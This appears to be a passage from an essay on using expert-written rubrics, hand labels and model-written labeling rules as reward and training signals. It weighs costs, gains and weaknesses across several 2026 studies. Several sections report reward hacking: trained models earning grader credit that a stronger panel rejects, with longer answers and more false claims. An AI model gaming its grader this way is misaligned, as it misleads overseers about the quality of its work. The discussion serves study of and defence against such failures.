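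The formula also explains why a graded score is more useful than a pass or fail. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work out how often this happens. If each answer passes with probability p, a group of G answers is uniform with probability

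p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight answers, that is 0.43, so 43% of such groups would be wasted.

### One principle for everything, or one rubric per prompt

A general principle, such as "do not invent sources", applies to every prompt, while the gym rubric applies to one question. Shan and Shao treat the two as the ends of a scale, with rubrics for a whole field in between. Using fixed principles means assuming that they suit every prompt. Prompt-specific rubrics can be far more exact, but somebody has to write each one.

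The difference in scale is very large. The first row below comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and the others come from collections that Rao and Callison-Burch used.

| Task | Expert criteria | Prompts they cover | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting search queries | 4 | about 79,000 | 0.00005 |
| Following complicated instructions | about 3,000 | 402 | 7.4 |
| Answering questions about AI research | 931 | 65 | 14.3 |

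HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger example of experts writing criteria for each prompt. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, it contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with a physician-written rubric covering matters such as factual accuracy, safety and communication. If each rubric took a physician half an hour (a hypothetical figure), writing all of them would take 2,500 hours.

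A prompt-specific rubric still saves some expert time, because it can grade any number of answers to its prompt. In Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so each rubric graded 80 answers. If grading one answer by hand takes a minute, half an hour of rubric writing replaces 80 minutes of grading. The keyword rules in the ten-hour example saved much more, since each took half an hour to write and labeled 6,000 documents on average. The rubric's saving grows with every further training run, though, because the same rubric can grade new answers that would otherwise have to be graded by hand.

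Many projects save experts' writing time by having a model draft the rubrics. Shan and Shao place *Rubrics as Rewards* among methods that generate a rubric for each prompt. Bansal and colleagues report that training with this and similar methods produced better models than training with a single overall score from a grading model. This evidence favors grading by separate criteria, but it doesn't measure what an expert's hour of writing is worth. Using a model to draft the rubrics also makes the result depend on that model as well as the one that applies them.

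### What a hundred graded examples produced

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tried to get a general rubric out of a small, fixed amount of expert time. Their model rewrites a user's question into a better search query. They turned expert judgment into a reward in four steps:

1. Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewritten queries from 0 to 2, according to whether the search found the answer, and explained why each rewrite did well or badly.
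2. The researchers distilled the explanations into four criteria, which a language model scores from 0 to 2. They are keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), naming the right people, places and terms (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean one-line query (0.15).
3. They compared the grader's scores with the experts' judgments before using them in training.
4. They trained the model on a blend of the rubric score and an automatic score for how well the search worked.

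They do not record the hours. Published times for a careful judgment with a justification range from 3 to 6 minutes, so the 100 pairs would take 5 to 10 hours.

| Reward used in training | Searches with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| No training, question left as it is | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

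The paper reports an improvement of up to 6% over the pass-or-fail reward. Training on that reward made the searches worse than using the question unchanged, so the gain over the unchanged question is only about two points. The rubric did help consistently, at all three weights tested, from 15% to 45% of the reward. Two grading models that were not used in training or given the rubric also rated the final answers higher, at 0.755 on average compared with 0.743.

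A two-point gain would justify perhaps ten hours of expert work, but it is hard to attribute the gain to the experts' knowledge. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary factual questions, and a careful person with no special training could have written the four criteria. Bansal and colleagues did not test a rubric written by such a person. They also describe the method as needing no correct answer for each question, but the automatic search score counts the passages that contain the correct answer, so all 79,000 training questions needed one. In a field without an answer key, the rubric would have to work without the search score, which is half of the reward.

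The check in step 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because the same 100 judgments were used to derive the criteria, to provide examples in the grader's instructions, and to test the grader. The paper gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with the experts. A second sample of 100 would have taken as much expert time as the first.

### Models as cheap labelers and rule writers

Some experts write criteria for models to apply, but models are now cheap enough to do much of the labeling and rule writing themselves. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, crowd workers cost about 8 cents per label and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) put the cost of running a model on one's own hardware at no more than a quarter of a cent per example, and the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro at about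 36 cents. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write labeling rules at a cost of $0.005 to $0.130 per 1,000 examples.

At those rates, labeling the 100,000 documents in the ten-hour example would cost roughly the following, assuming texts of similar length:

| Method | Cost of 100,000 labels |
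|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes rules and a program applies them | $0.50 to $13 |
| GPT-5.2 labels each document | $110 |
| A model on the project's own hardware labels each document | up to $250 |
| One crowd worker labels each document | $8,300 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro labels each document | $36,000 |

An expert working at a minute per document would need almost 1,700 hours.

EXPONA, built by Lam and colleagues, still starts with hand labels. It gives GPT-4.1 a description of the task and the class names, and the model writes up to 20 keyword rules. Up to 40 more rules are small classifiers that learn from the hand labels and abstain when unsure. EXPONA then drops the rules that do badly on the hand-labeled examples and combines the rest with a label model. The scores below are F1, weighted by class size, for the same small neural network.

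| Task | Classes | Hand labels | Trained on the hand labels | Trained on the rules' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | 2 | 18 | 71.3 | 87.0 |
| Spam in text messages | 2 | 77 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Mood of financial comments | 3 | 87 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 10 | 241 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| Purpose of a spoken request | 18 | 337 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| News topics | 4 | 1,800 | 80.5 | 82.7 |

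The two large gains came with fewer than 100 hand labels, and most of the others are small, as one would expect from the crossover results. At 30 minutes each, 60 rules would take an expert 30 hours to write, and a gain of two points would not justify that time. But a program can now produce the rules for a few cents, so any gain is worth having, provided that somebody checks the result.

The rules GPT-4.1 writes contain only information the model already has about the task. An earlier system of this kind used a keyword rule that looked for phrases such as "terrible" and "rude staff". The rule abstained on a review that complained of wrong opening hours because the review contained none of those phrases.

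Exam grading allows a closer comparison between written criteria and hand labels. Rao and Callison-Burch used 1,240 students' answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, working from the written criteria alone, agreed with the marks on 78.0% of a held-out sample of 819 judgments. Adding five marked examples raised agreement to 80.7%. In earlier research, RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model, had reached 86.8% after training on the marked answers (about 6,700 judgments, estimated from the size of the collection). RoBERTa also read the criteria, so the result is evidence for adding hand labels to written criteria, but not for using hand labels alone.

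The teaching assistants had to mark those exams anyway, so the labels took no extra time. An expert with no existing labels would probably accept 80.7% for writing 27 criteria and marking five answers, unless the remaining errors were serious.

### What is left for the expert

If a model can write the rules, apply them and label the easy cases, the expert's time is best spent on what the model gets wrong. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) studied this for codebooks, the written instructions that labelers follow. With a little expert input, language models revised a codebook until it gave better results than one that experts had written. Giving feedback on difficult cases seemed a better use of experts' time than editing the instructions or verifying the revisions. The method finds those cases by looking for disagreement between models, so it misses mistakes that all the models share.

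Rao and Callison-Burch found something similar when they wrote instructions for a small model that reviews scientific papers. Their grader scored the reviews against a ten-item rubric:

| Instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| One vague line | 0.47 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 |
| The vague line, after one revision by a model | 0.85 |

With a different grader and new reviews, the model's revision scored 0.74 and the expert's instructions 0.78. Either way, the model nearly matched or slightly beat the expert at writing instructions. It could do so because its feedback came from the rubric, which already stated what a good review contains.

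Experts still have to decide what counts as good. A model has no information about how a particular firm treats doubtful clauses until a lawyer there provides it. She may find it easier to correct the model's mistakes than to write a definition, since people often know more than they can put into words. Each correction is a hand label, and a model can use a few of them to write a better rule.

### When the grader misreads a criterion

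A criterion applied by a model can fail in more ways than a keyword search. The expert may have written a bad criterion, or the grading model may misapply a good one. The model being trained then learns to write whatever earns credit. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises but the quality does not.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by grading the same answers twice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One grader supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the answers, but only for measurement. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that had just begun to earn credit and calculated

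exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

The figure is probably an underestimate, because one dissenting panel model is enough to excuse a credit. A repeat of the experiment used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Field and grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
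|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. By the end of the medical run, the whole panel rejected about two of every three new credits. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise.

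The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake, which the gym rubric can illustrate:

- Partial credit for compound criteria (36%). A criterion requires an answer to mention the missing notice and the missing reason, and the grader accepts an answer that mentions only the notice.
- Reading in what is not there (35%). The answer never says that the law leaves out negotiated terms, but the grader infers it from a remark about "standard contracts".
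- Matching the topic only (29%). A criterion requires a particular legal test, and the grader accepts a general remark about consumer rights.

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both graders. This suggests splitting a criterion like "mentions A and B" in two, which takes an expert almost no time and removes the most common type of mistake.

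Of the remedies in the experiment, a better grader worked best, and it costs money rather than expert time. On HealthBench, with the physicians' own criteria, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. Even the weak grader's model ended above its starting point, which was about 0.23 as calculated from the published figures.

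Stopping training in time is another remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped narrowing in the middle of training, around when the panel's score peaked. Nothing in the training score indicated the peak. But the benefit was small. In the three medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the best training score instead of the true peak lowered the panel's score by less than 2%.

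### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the original model. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

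| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more false claims, probably because 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer might mislead. A model that keeps adding facts will meet more criteria and lose few points for the errors it adds.

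The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence against expert-written criteria than it looks, because a program generated these rubrics from reference answers. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight goes to errors and unwanted content, although the researchers saw a similar pattern there. Also, no person compared the answers. When judging without the rubric, the panel was instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which would have counted against the trained model. I expect doctors would agree that the answers had become too long, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

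Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults, adding criteria against specific kinds of bad answer, and updating the rubrics during training, but they did not test any of these. Adding criteria and updating rubrics take more writing time, and updating has to happen while the expert can still see what the model has begun to do.

### How this differs from fixed wrong labels

When keyword rules label a fixed collection, the share of wrong labels stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the examples that the grader judges. If the grader overlooks invented court cases, and 1% of answers contain one at first, it grades those answers wrongly. They earn high rewards, so the model writes more of them, and the share of wrong grades grows even though the rubric and the grader stay the same.

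Systematic grading errors are worse when a model trains against the grader than in a fixed collection of data, and a check sample drawn before training gives little warning of them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments. The weak grader scored 76.3 (F1, averaged over passes and fails) and the strong one 80.2. An expert who saw those scores might reasonably have chosen the cheaper, weak grader, but in training its exploitation rate ended about three times as high as the strong grader's.

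The expert would have to check again as training goes on. Reading 100 new answers at each of five points would take more than eight hours of a ten-hour budget, at a minute per answer. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers may be a better choice, because answers that exploit the grading criteria are concentrated there, although such a sample cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate.

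A second grading model is a cheaper check. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. The grading cost about $12. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the model before and after training, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24).

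The second test is inconclusive, as Rao and Callison-Burch say. The smaller gain might mean that the model had learned to write answers that Gemini in particular scores highly. But the second test used different answers as well as a different grader, and the researchers had picked the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts, which inflates the first figure. Giving the same answers to both graders would be a cleaner test and would cost a few more dollars.

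### What defenders of written criteria reply

Defenders of written criteria can point out that hand labels don't prevent reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues note that models also exploit reward models trained on human comparisons. The fault is then somewhere inside a neural network, and the usual repair is to collect more comparisons. When a model exploits a rubric, Bansal and colleagues argue, an expert can trace the score to a named criterion and correct it. Changing a sentence takes her minutes, but the training must be run again, and each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs occupied 16 high-end processors for a day and a half.

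Bansal and colleagues also argue that their results look like real improvement, because the outside graders' scores rose along with the rubric score. But their model had less room to cheat than Mahmoud and colleagues' model, which could write up to 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) and earned all its reward from the rubric. Bansal and colleagues' model wrote one-line search queries, lost points for long ones, and earned at least 55% of its reward from search results that it could not fake with wording. Combining a rubric with a measured outcome seems wise wherever one exists, but in medicine or law there often isn't one.

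Expert-written criteria may also hold up better than generated ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the model's answers became a third shorter, whereas answers grew longer with the generated medical rubrics. The experiment's criteria concern following instructions, including format and style, so the comparison with medical tasks is loose.

Sometimes there is no need to train on the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each medical rubric into the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, higher than the trained model ever scored without the rubric in its instructions. Experts can't write a separate rubric for every new question a model will receive, but they can put one general principle in its instructions, check on a few dozen examples whether the model follows it, and then decide whether training is worthwhile.

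Bansal and colleagues concede that a rubric suited to the graded sample may still drift from what experts want on other questions. Their answer is to have experts grade new examples from time to time. Each round would take another 5 to 10 hours if it is as large as the first.
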